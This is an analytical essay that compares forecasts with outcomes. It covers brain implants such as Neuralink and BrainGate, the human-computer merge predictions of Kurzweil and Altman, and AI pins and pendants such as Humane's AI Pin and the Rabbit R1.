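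Cyberkinetics never won approval for BrainGate. It had raised just over $15 million and expected to need another $40 million to $50 million to do so. UChicago Medicine's *Brain-computer link lets paralyzed patients convert thoughts into actions* reported four patients in a trial meant for five. *Researchers and Entrepreneurs Move to Revive BrainGate* (Pope, 2010) says that the share price began to fall in 2006 and that Surgenor could not raise the money the company needed. In August 2008 the company disclosed that it was leaving the trial to concentrate on a device for regenerating spinal nerves, according to Roush's *Cyberkinetics Loses Energy*. It then ran out of money while waiting for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve that device.

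An entrepreneur bought the BrainGate patents in April 2009 for less than $1 million, and Donoghue's group continued the research as an academic trial. Surgenor's product never went on sale, so his forecast was off by at least 18 years. The obvious explanation is lack of money, though investors might have put in more if the device had done more for Nagle. Neuralink is a partial test of this explanation, because it has raised about 90 times as much as Cyberkinetics had by 2005.

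### Neuralink's forecasts and their outcomes

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. To implant its device, a surgeon removes a disc of skull and a robot sews fine threads lined with electrodes into the motor cortex. The coin-sized device then sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive the implant on 28 January 2024. A swimming accident had paralysed him eight years earlier, and he had been using a touchscreen with a stick held in his mouth.

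Musk's forecasts come from interviews, posts and presentations. Neuralink's planned surgery numbers come from investor documents that Bloomberg reported on in 2023 and 2025. The last column gives lateness for events and the forecast ratio for numbers.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Musk: a product for severe brain injuries on the market | About 2021 | None on sale | At least 5 years |
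| April 2017 | Musk: usable by people with no disability | 2025–2027 | No such product | Open until April 2027 |
| July 2019 | Musk: FDA approval for human trials | End of 2020 | May 2023 | 2.4 years |
| February 2021 | Musk: first human trials, "if things go well" | End of 2021 | January 2024 | 2.1 years |
| December 2021 and April 2022 | Musk: first implant in a person | End of 2022 | January 2024 | 1.1 years |
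| November 2022 | Musk: implant in a person within six months | May 2023 | January 2024 | 8 months |
| 2023 | Investor plan: 11 surgeries | 2024 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | Investor plan: 27 surgeries | 2025 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | Investor plan: 79 surgeries | 2026 | At least 11 by late November | Up to 7 |
| 2023 | Investor plan: 499 surgeries, then 22,204 | 2027, 2030 | Not yet due | Open |
| 2024 | Musk: implants in the "high single digits" | 2024 | 3 | 2.3–3 |
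| 2024 | Musk: over 1,000 people "achievable" | 2026 | More than 30 | Up to 33 |
| 2024 | Musk: millions of people within ten years | 2034 | Not yet due | Open |
| January 2025 | Musk: 20 to 30 more implants | 2025 | 16 | 1.3–1.9 |
| April 2025 | Musk: first vision implant | 2025 | Awaiting approval in January 2026 | Missed |
| 2025 | Investor documents: 2,000 surgeries a year | 2029 | Not yet due | Open |
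| 2025 | Investor documents: 20,000 surgeries a year | 2031 | Not yet due | Open |

### Four dates for the first patient

Levy's *Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials* lists most of the dates Musk gave for human trials, and Fortune reported the one he gave in December 2021. Each time, the wait from the day he spoke was between two and just over three times as long as he had predicted. In July 2019 he allowed about 17 months for FDA approval, which took 46. In November 2022 he allowed six months for the first implant, which took 14. His misses shrank from more than two years to eight months, mostly because the event was closer when he made the later predictions.

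The last of these forecasts, which gave six months, was more reasonable than it looks. The FDA approved the trial within that time, in May 2023, and Neuralink then needed eight more months to choose a patient and operate. The April 2022 forecast is harder to defend. Neuralink staff told Reuters that the FDA had already rejected the company's application early that year, but Musk still named the end of the year, though he called the date aspirational.

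Employees also said that Neuralink kept missing its internal deadlines for FDA approval, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Musk's public dates were therefore probably too early because the whole company underestimated how long approval would take, not just because he gave the public earlier dates than his engineers worked to.

### Surgeries planned and surgeries done

The 2023 plan is the most useful forecast in the table because it gives a number for every year and Neuralink wrote it for potential investors. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials* (Becker's) lists the figures, along with an estimated cost to the company of $10,500 per operation and a price to insurers of $40,000.

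The best record of outcomes is ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a page run by Musk fans that lists every known recipient by date. It has some mistakes, such as giving a spinal cord injury as the diagnosis of the first British patient, who has motor neurone disease (ALS) according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. But its count of three implants in 2024 matches what Musk said in January 2025, reported in Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025), and what Neuralink wrote that February.

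The plan had called for 38 surgeries by the end of 2025. By ElonX's count, 19 people had implants by then, half as many as planned. Neuralink announced 21 trial participants four weeks later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Musk*. That is a good result for this field, where some forecasts for glasses and headsets were more than 30 times too high.

Musk's statements about the coming year were about as accurate as the plan. His "high single digits" for 2024 was closer to the actual number than the 11 surgeries in the plan shown to investors, and his 20 to 30 for 2025 was close to the plan's 27. His longer-range statements differed much more from the plan. According to Fintool, he suggested that more than 1,000 people could have implants by 2026, over eight times the total of 117 that the company's plan from a year earlier implied for the end of 2026. "Achievable" and "could" describe the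 top of a range, but even the plan's total now looks about four times too high.

The plan has also become less accurate with time. Neuralink went from 12 to 21 participants in the four months to January 2026. Reports in June described a 26th recipient, and in November the company put its total at more than 30, according to Silverman, so the next nine or so participants took about ten months. Unless the true number is well above 30, Neuralink has done fewer operations in 2026 than in 2025. The plan's forecast of 79 surgeries for 2026 will be several times too high, and the number done this year, Neuralink's third of operating on people, looks closer to the plan's figure for the first year.

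That slowdown is weak evidence about demand, since more than 10,000 people are on Neuralink's waiting list. The early trials are feasibility studies, which admit few patients, and the pace has depended on how many regulators allow. Barrow Neurological Institute, the Phoenix hospital that operated on Arbaugh, said in its *PRIME Study Site Announcement* that the first trial was open only to people aged 22 or over who had quadriplegia and a caregiver. Much of the jump in late 2025 came from Britain, where Neuralink implanted seven people in the last three months of the year after opening a trial. It had taken the company almost two years to reach ten in the United States.

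Musk also announced on the last day of 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Neuralink may well have built the production line, but it has had little need for it, having done about a dozen operations in eleven months.

The main reason for optimism is how much patients use the implant. By September 2025 the 12 people who had one had used it for more than 15,000 hours in total, and Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, said they averaged 7 hours 40 minutes a day. The day after surgery, UCLH's first patient moved a cursor with his thoughts and went home. This is a large improvement on twenty years ago, when Nagle could use BrainGate only when a technician came to him. Neuralink selected these volunteers and supports them closely, but they probably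 wouldn't use the implant for about half their waking hours just to please the company.

### What the targets for 2029 and 2031 require

In the 2025 documents, Neuralink expected approval to sell its Telepathy implant by 2029, with 2,000 surgeries a year bringing in $100 million. It aimed for 20,000 surgeries and at least $1 billion by 2031, according to Reuters. Both pairs of figures work out to $50,000 per surgery, a quarter more than the price in the 2023 plan.

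Reports differ on whether the 2023 plan's 22,204 was a yearly number or a running total. If it was yearly, the new documents moved the target back by one year and cut it by a tenth. The expected growth before then also slipped by about a year. Going from 499 surgeries in 2027 to 22,204 in 2030 would have required growth of about 3.5 times a year, which implies more than 1,700 surgeries in 2028. Neuralink now expects 2,000 in 2029. This one-year slip over two years is small compared with Cyberkinetics' delays.

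To reach 2,000 surgeries in 2029, Neuralink would have to grow faster than it has at any point so far. If it finishes 2026 with about 12 surgeries for the year, which is probably fewer than in 2025, the annual number would have to multiply by 5.5 every year for three years.

Most of that growth would have to follow approval, and the trial that could lead to approval is only starting. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared its LINK trial, which the company called the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company bases its application to sell a device. The announcement did not give the number of participants or an end date. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that researchers will follow participants for 24 months after surgery.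 If the last operation is a year after the first, follow-up would run into 2030. Approval in 2029 is possible, since a small trial could fill quickly and the FDA could decide on earlier results, but that schedule leaves almost no room for the kind of delays Neuralink has had at every earlier stage.

LINK is also for people with ALS, which is much rarer than spinal cord injury. An approval based on LINK might at first cover only people with ALS, and 2,000 surgeries a year would then require a large share of the available patients.

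The target of 20,000 procedures a year is also limited by the number of eligible patients. At that rate, Neuralink would get through its waiting list in six months. By Barrow's figures, about 18,000 people a year suffer a spinal cord injury in the United States and some 302,000 are living with one, but only some of them have lost the use of their hands. The company seems to recognise this limit, because it does not expect most of its patients to be paralysed. In the same documents, it planned to launch its vision implant, Blindsight, in 2030 and increase to 10,000 of those procedures a year, according to Medical Device Network. It also planned a third product, Deep, for tremors and Parkinson's disease. Perhaps half of the 2031 target therefore depends on Blindsight, which nobody had received when Neuralink wrote the documents.

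Musk's prediction of "millions" by 2034 would require even faster growth. If Neuralink meets both targets and keeps increasing its surgeries at the rate they imply, about 3.2-fold a year, it will have operated on just over 900,000 people by the end of 2034.

### Implants for sight and speech

Blindsight is meant to send images from a camera directly to the visual cortex, so that people whose eyes or optic nerves do not work could see at low resolution. The FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation in September 2024, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. In April 2025 Musk said the first patient would receive it that year, according to The Deep View. No patient had received it by that July, according to Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031*, and in January 2026 Musk was still waiting for approval. By May the company expected its first patient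 by the end of 2026.

Neuralink's speech implant has been delayed in a similar way. It is meant to turn attempted or imagined words into text, a goal similar to the one Facebook abandoned in 2021, but with electrodes inside the skull. According to ElonX, Neuralink planned the first one for 2025 and regulators had approved a trial, but ElonX's page still listed no participants in January 2026.

Neuralink takes about as long to start each new product as it took to start the first, even though it now has a working robot, trained surgeons and a relationship with the FDA. Each part of the brain needs its own evidence, because reading movement from the motor cortex does not show that stimulating the visual cortex is safe. Experience with one implant therefore speeds up the next by less than investors might hope.

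### Other companies, and China

Neuralink's rivals have a mixed record of keeping to faster schedules, so it is unclear whether its delays were the company's fault. Synchron threads its electrodes into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so surgeons do not have to open the skull. It had US clearance for human trials in 2021 and, after operating on four people in Australia, implanted its first American patient in July 2022, a year and a half before Arbaugh's surgery. According to the Taipei Times, Musk had become frustrated with Neuralink's slow progress and approached Synchron that year about a possible investment.

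Synchron had an early lead but was not the first to reach a pivotal trial. LINK is the first American pivotal trial for any implanted BCI, so neither Synchron nor two other well-funded American companies, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics, had begun one by November 2026. Precision, which the former Neuralink co-founder Benjamin Rapoport helped to start, lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain without piercing it. It has raised more than $155 million, according to Fintool. Paradromics is developing a system that Fintool describes as able to record from over 65,000 neurons at once. This claim about the hardware does not predict how many patients will have it or when.

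These companies have different designs and managers, but none yet has a product that an American patient can buy for everyday use. The common cause is probably the series of trials that any brain implant has to pass. In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* compared Neuralink with NeuroPace, a company founded in 1997 that makes an implant to detect and interrupt epileptic seizures. The implant won approval in 2013, 16 years after the company's founding, for a serious illness that surgeons already treated by operating on the brain. At that pace, Neuralink would have an approved product in 2032, three years after its own target. Surgenor's forecast had allowed Cyberkinetics six or seven years from its founding.

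One case is a weak basis for a base rate, but a forecast based on it would have been much more accurate than Musk's forecast of 2021 or Surgenor's of 2007 or 2008.

In 2026 Chinese authorities approved implanted BCIs for medical use and arranged payment for the treatment, about three years before Neuralink expects to reach that point in the United States. A prediction in 2023 that a patient would be able to get a brain interface outside a trial before 2030 would have been right, though not because of Neuralink. Approval and payment remove two of the reasons so few people have had implants, so the number of operations in Chinese hospitals over the next two or three years will be the first good evidence of how many eligible patients want one.

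### People without disabilities

No company sells a brain implant to healthy people, and none has a trial under way that could lead to one. In interviews with the blogger Tim Urban in April 2017, Musk forecast that this would change. Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why) quotes him as aiming to have a treatment for severe brain injuries on the market "in about four years". GeekWire's *Brain-computer interface* quotes his longer estimate, that the technology was "about eight to 10 years away" from being usable by people with no disability. Musk added that this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people. Fortune (2017) reported that condition, but later retellings tend to drop it.

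The April 2017 forecast that healthy people would be able to use a brain implant in eight to ten years gave a date between April 2025 and April 2027. Neuralink no longer expects to meet it. In September 2025 Seo told an audience in Seoul that someone "otherwise healthy" would get an implant in about three to four years, which means 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 IBTimes UK gave the goal as 2030. Even if Neuralink achieves it, giving an implant to one healthy person is a much smaller step than making a product that healthy people can use.

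At least one healthy person has already had a brain implant. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 on a scientist who had the surgery in Central America to research his own brain and suffered life-threatening complications. In late 2022, Elon Musk confirmed that he would get an implant in one of Neuralink's demonstrations, according to Fortune (2022), but he gave no date, so nobody can score the promise.

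A writer at MIT Technology Review responded to Musk's estimate for healthy people with "I say it's not going to happen", a forecast that will prove correct if it holds for four more months. The writer argued that opening a skull always puts a life at risk, so regulators would want extraordinary evidence of safety before allowing it for convenience. The FDA's permissions still cover only people with severe neurological conditions. A regulator can accept a small risk of bleeding or infection for someone who otherwise operates a screen with a stick held in the mouth, because the benefit is large, but almost any risk outweighs the benefit to someone with working hands.

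Musk answers that the benefit would be large for everyone. He told Urban that speech and typing have an "incredibly low data rate" and that a direct connection could be faster by many orders of magnitude. The present implant does not achieve this. It reads the intention to move a cursor, so it does the same job as a mouse. The highest speed in ElonX's table is 10.39 bits a second, or about 620 bits a minute. Kaifosh and Reardon reported 528 bits a minute for handwriting with Meta's wristband. The comparison is rough because pointing at squares and writing letters are different tasks, but a healthy person could get most of the implant's speed from a wristband without surgery.

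According to Urban's essay, Neuralink's team thought an interface might have to record a million neurons at once to transform society. In 2017 the most anyone could record was about 500, and that number had been doubling every 7.4 years. At that rate it would reach a million around the end of the century. If it doubled every 18 months, as in the early decades of computer chips, it would reach a million by 2034. Musk also said the operation would have to become as automatic as laser eye surgery, because there are too few neurosurgeons to do it at scale.

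Urban used laser eye surgery as a hopeful precedent. By his figures, it grew from 20,000 people a year to 2 million a year in two decades, or about 26% a year. That operation takes minutes, doesn't open the skull and corrects a problem that hundreds of millions of people have. If Neuralink did reach 20,000 operations in 2031 and then grew as fast as laser eye surgery did, it would reach 2 million a year in about 2051.

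## Predictions that people will merge with computers

Musk's idea of a brain implant for healthy people is part of an older, broader prediction that people will gradually merge with their computers. The prediction is more about how people will live than about a product, and it comes mostly from people who also forecast AI. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a reading machine for blind people and has published predictions with dates since 1990. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a vaguer version in 2017 and later co-founded a company to connect brains to computers.

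### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil bases his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially. He extends that trend and describes how people will live with the machines it makes possible.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil described daily life in 2009 and 2019. The forum post *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes the predictions for 2019. In a Q&A about *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he said he expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to link brains to computers. He also predicted that the Singularity, when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, would occur in 2045. He kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

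| Made | Due | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2009 | Personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" | Disputed |
| 1999 | 2009 | Computer displays in eyeglasses "are also used" | True, by small numbers of people |
| 1999 | 2019 | Displays in glasses and contact lenses are "the primary interface" with other people and the web | About 713,000 smart glasses shipped that year |
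| 2005 | 2010 | "Images will be written directly to our retina" | Niche products only |
| 2005 | 2030s | The nonbiological part of human intelligence "will predominate" | Not yet due |
| 2024 | About 2034 | Simple brain interfaces affect daily life "much like smartphones do today" | Not yet due |
| 2024 | 2030s | People connect the upper layers of the brain to the cloud | Not yet due |

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule", but by his own figures, progress seems to have been somewhat slower than he forecast. In 2005 he said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would multiply it by about 260,000 over 18 years. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The forecast increase was about 23 times the actual one, and at the actual rate of growth, reaching the forecast level would take about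 six more years. This comparison is rough, because "about every year" is loose and covered several measures. The growth was still enormous, and Kurzweil was right that it would continue.

His forecasts about what people would wear were wrong for a different reason. Cheaper computing made smart glasses and headsets possible, but it did not make them light or give people a reason to put them on.

### Who scored the predictions, and how

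Early in 2010 Kurzweil told a critic that the 1999 book contained 108 predictions for 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. That October Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions from the same book and marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

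Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked outsiders to do the same job. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the web forum LessWrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Nine of the 18 who signed up sent in ratings, on a scale of 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) and 5 (false). Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose which ones to rate. Some rated only ten and one rated all 172, for a total of 531 ratings.

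Armstrong allowed two extra years, to the end of 2011, but told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated nearly the same list more harshly.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers, 105 statements and 3,078 ratings. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These concerned simulated presence, such as phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images into the eye.

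| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

For Kurzweil, "mostly true" here means "essentially correct". His remaining predictions were partially correct, and the volunteers' remaining ratings were "cannot decide".

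Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported, since two separate groups put his accuracy at less than half of what he claimed. Whether he was an acceptable forecaster is less certain. Armstrong argued that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody knows what score chance would give, because the statements differ widely in difficulty. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and then that most local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer who marked the first statement false and the second true pointed out that the second was close to trivial.

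Other futurists are a better comparison for Kurzweil. Luu graded several of them in *Futurist predictions* and was much harsher than Armstrong's volunteers, giving Kurzweil 7%. But he gave the physicist Michio Kaku only 3%, so Kurzweil's record may be poor but still ordinary for a futurist.

### When is a computer in someone's clothing?

One person could honestly mark Kurzweil's prediction about computers in clothing and jewellery correct, and another could mark it false. As evidence that it had come true, Kurzweil cited iPods that people clipped to their sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear, computers inside hearing aids, smartphones, and a brand of jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He noted that he had predicted only that such computers would be common, not that all computers would take these forms.

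Most readers in 1999 would not have considered a phone in a pocket to be a computer embedded in clothing. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, pointed out that handheld computers and early smartphones had appeared in the mid-1990s. If carrying one counts, part of Kurzweil's prediction had come true before he published it, and the only part left was that such devices would become more popular.

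The word "commonly" is equally hard to interpret. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing common once somebody sells it, whereas most people mean that they wouldn't be surprised to see one. A reasonable threshold would be a fifth of American adults regularly wearing clothing or ornaments with built-in computers.

By that standard the prediction was false in 2009, when Fitbit had only just begun selling its first tracker. Watches and bands had just met the standard by Pew's 2019 survey, so that part of the prediction came true about ten years late. Rings, earrings and clothing still have not met it.

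Kurzweil had a stronger case than his critics on eyeglass displays. They called his prediction false, and he replied that he had never said such displays would be common. Several companies did sell them, including Vuzix, whose sunglasses showed a virtual 67-inch screen. But his full prediction described a tiny laser that would draw on the retina while the wearer still saw the room, and only some of those products fit that description. The prediction was also little use to anyone deciding what to build, since hardly anyone bought such glasses.

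Kurzweil's general defence is that a few years' delay should not count against him, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. He used the same reasoning about a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil wrote that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the money, but his vision would still be "essentially correct".

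This defence is a fair reply to someone who says that a thing will never happen, but it is a weak defence of a forecast about products. Kurzweil himself began studying trends because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing. A company that had designed a smartwatch for the world he predicted for 2009 would have been about ten years early.

Some of Kurzweil's admirers suggest that his predictions are consistently a decade early. If so, his prediction about glasses and contact lenses should come true in 2029, but it almost certainly won't. IDC has forecast 43 million headsets and smart glasses for that year, too few to make them most people's primary way of reaching others. Another suggestion is that change takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects, which would put the date at 2039.

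### Altman's merge

Altman's essay *The Merge* is often cited for saying that "most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075" for the year in which humans and machines will merge. Altman was reporting guesses made by people in Silicon Valley, and the range also covered the possibility that AI or a genetically enhanced species would overtake humanity instead. Altman himself thought the merge had already begun and would probably come sooner than most people expected. He wrote that phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought.

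Altman's prediction that people will merge with computers can't be scored, because he did not say what would count as a merge. He wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains, or might "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Some people have already become close friends with a chatbot, though hardly anyone has plugged electrodes into their brain. A forecast that covers both outcomes was unlikely to be wrong. In a later essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", which is no easier to check.

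Altman's public emphasis has also changed. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 essay with a post of 1 May 2026, in which he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". In 2017 he thought that people who failed to merge might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a species that starts up its successor and then fades away.

### Merge Labs

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company. It raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* ranks it second to Neuralink in funding among American companies in the field and describes its focus as non-invasive.

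Merge Labs has given the most cautious timeline of any company in this field. It calls itself a research lab that will "think in decades rather than years", and at its launch it gave no dates for clinical trials or applications to regulators, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. This caution is sensible after Facebook's experience with its prediction of a "few years". If "decades" means at least two, a product would arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest, well after the brain connections that Kurzweil expects in the 2030s.

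OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea, since it sells AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company sees brain interfaces as a more natural way for people to use AI.

Kurzweil's 2024 forecast for about 2034 is bolder and easier to make precise. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, the question might be whether at least half of American adults will use a device daily that reads brain activity by the end of 2034, since most of them use smartphones daily. That is very unlikely. Even Neuralink's targets imply fewer than a million implants by then, so nearly all the users would have to wear EEG headsets or similar devices, which few people have wanted so far.

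### Keeping up with AI

Kurzweil and Altman both reason that AI will become more capable than any person, and that people who don't merge with it will then lose influence over what happens. Fortune reports Kurzweil's view that by 2045 "strictly biological" humans will be unable to keep up. He argues that people who connect their brains to AI will gain its abilities, making it an extension of them instead of a competitor. Altman put more weight on conflict. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The argument still has supporters. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which cites Altman, says it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without "the accelerated fusion of man and machine".

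Capable AI arrived before brain interfaces came into wide use, and people type or talk to it on phones and computers they already owned. A brain interface therefore has to be much better than a phone with a chatbot, not just better than having no AI.

This reply does not show that Kurzweil had the order wrong, because he always expected human-level AI in 2029 and brain connections afterwards. Supporters of the merge can also say that screens are a stopgap. Musk complains that speech and typing are slow, and they are slow ways to send information to a computer. But a chatbot already writes faster than anyone can read, so a faster connection into the brain would help only if people could also understand faster, which no interface has yet shown.

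Kurzweil expects the nonbiological parts of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, which would leave the brain with less than 0.1% of the total. A merged person would then think hardly any better than the AI alone. The person could still have a say over the goals, and Altman's hope that people and machines will form "one team" depends on that.

A close connection to a computer does not guarantee that the person stays in control. Altman gave the phone as an example of a merge already under way, and wrote that he was "extremely addicted to the internet" and struggled to resist the influence of algorithms. An implant that carried the same influence directly into the brain would presumably be harder to stop using.

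The argument also depends on the interfaces being ready in time. Neuralink still operates only on trial volunteers with severe disabilities, and Merge Labs is planning on a timescale of decades. If AI overtakes people around 2030, as Kurzweil predicts, anyone trying to keep up over the following ten years will have to rely on phones, computers and any devices they are willing to wear.

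## AI pins and pendants

In 2023 start-ups began selling pins and pendants that provide only an AI assistant. Because AI glasses also serve as sunglasses and headphones, pins and pendants are the most direct test so far of whether people want to carry AI around in a separate device. Few people bought them, and the only clear sales target a maker announced was about ten times actual sales.

### The Humane AI Pin

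Humane, a company led by former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, announced its AI Pin in November 2023. According to Axios' *Humane will take orders for its $699 Ai Pin next week* (2023), the pin attached to clothing with a magnet and worked without a phone. The wearer controlled it by touch, voice or gesture, and it answered aloud or projected a one-colour display onto the wearer's hand. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for calls, texts and AI queries, or nearly $1,000 for the first year. At launch it could not give directions or open email.

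Humane said it aimed to sell 100,000 pins in the first year and that its manufacturers could make more. By early April 2024 it had about 10,000 orders, according to Engadget's *Humane is said to be seeking a $1 billion buyout*, citing the New York Times. When the reviews then came out, Marques Brownlee, a well-known YouTube reviewer, called the pin "the worst product I've ever reviewed".

Hardly anyone seems to have bought one after that. In August The Verge reported that Humane had shipped about 10,000 pins and accessories in total, and that customers had cancelled around 1,000 orders before shipping. Most buyers therefore probably ordered before they could read a review. From May to August Humane took back more pins than it sold, and the number still with buyers fell from 8,000 in June to about 7,000, according to Quartz. Humane said the financial data contained "inaccuracies" but did not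 specify any (MacRumors, 2024).

Humane's sales target was about 10 times the number of pins shipped and about 14 times the number buyers kept. These counts cover only the first four months. Humane cut the price to $499 in October, and nobody has published sales figures for the period after August. But even if the price cut had doubled total sales, the target would still have been about five times the number sold.

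That is a very large error for a one-year forecast. By comparison, IDC's March 2023 forecast of that year's headset shipments was 1.5 times the actual figure. Humane also had some warning, because friends and relatives who tried the pin before launch had raised concerns about how well it worked. But 100,000 was a target as well as a forecast, and a company that had raised $230 million could hardly have announced a target of 10,000.

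Humane hoped to sell itself for as much as $1 billion. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. HP (2025) said the purchase included Humane's software platform, its engineers and more than 300 patents and patent applications, and described uses for them in computers, printers and conference rooms. It did not mention the pin, which it was retiring, according to Fortune's *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025). The pins stopped working at the end of February, less than a year after the first shipped.

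### The Rabbit R1

The Rabbit R1, a handheld device with a small screen, is neither a pin nor a pendant, but it went on sale at about the same time as Humane's AI Pin and had the same purpose. It cost $199 and needed no subscription. Inverse reported 100,000 pre-orders since January 2024, ten times as many as Humane had. The low price probably helped, and most of these buyers ordered before any reviews appeared.

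That September, Fast Company quoted Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, as saying that 5,000 people used the R1 each day, which would be 5% of buyers. 9to5Mac and others repeated the number. Lyu later said that he had been misquoted and had meant that 5,000 people were using the R1 at any given moment. Davis reports the correction in *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time*.

The corrected figure is hard to believe if "using" means talking to the device. If 5% of all R1s are in use at any given moment, the average R1 is in use for 5% of the day, or 72 minutes. That would be remarkably high, given that The Verge's reviewer wrote that "the whole thing just feels broken". Lyu may have been counting devices that were switched on and connected. The R1's active use is therefore unknown, and the widely repeated 5% is not comparable with the abandonment figures for watches and fitness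 bands.

### Pendants that listen all day

The Friend pendant, which costs $129, listens to its wearer's conversations and comments on them by text message. In autumn 2025 its maker spent more than $1 million on posters in the New York subway, and passers-by wrote complaints about surveillance and artificial friendship on many of them. Soon after the campaign began, the company had reportedly sold about 3,000 pendants, which would have brought in less than $400,000 at full price. This sales figure is too early to measure the campaign's full effect. As with camera glasses, the people who objected may never have been likely buyers.

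In July 2025, Amazon agreed to buy Bee, which sold a $50 gadget, usually worn on the wrist, that listened through the day and produced summaries and reminders. In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which sold a $99 pendant that recorded and transcribed conversations. Meta stopped selling the pendant and promised to support existing owners for at least another year.

These purchases are weak evidence that people wanted the devices. Neither Amazon nor Meta disclosed what it paid, and a large company may want a start-up's engineers or software more than its product, as HP clearly did when it bought Humane.

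### What better AI would fix

Both Humane and Rabbit released products that were not ready. Lyu said Rabbit had to launch the R1 early to beat the big technology companies. The R1's main attraction was software that would log in to websites and order things for the owner, but Rabbit had still not released it five months after launch. Better AI models should fix many of these problems, and models have improved a lot since 2024. They would not have fixed the pin's charging case, which Humane told customers to stop using because it was a fire risk.

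Competition from smartphones is a harder problem to solve. SiliconANGLE's *HP to acquire assets from ‘Ai Pin’ maker Humane in $116M deal* (2025) noted that the pin could do nothing that most smartphones couldn't. Better AI models do not change that, because phone apps can use them too. Davis made a similar point about the R1, whose promised features Apple and Google were already planning to build into phones.

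Tony Fadell, who helped to create the iPod and the iPhone, argues that OpenAI needs a separate device with its own microphones, cameras and location sensors, because Apple's privacy rules keep the company from getting that information out of the iPhone (Edwards, 2026, *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*). An assistant that knows more about its owner's surroundings can give better answers. Fadell expects something like a smartphone without a screen that sends what it senses through the owner's phone to AI agents.

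This is a better reason for OpenAI to make a device than for anyone to buy one. The owner gains only if the extra information makes the answers noticeably better than the phone's. If information about the owner's surroundings matters most, Apple and Google have the advantage, because they already control the phone's sensors.

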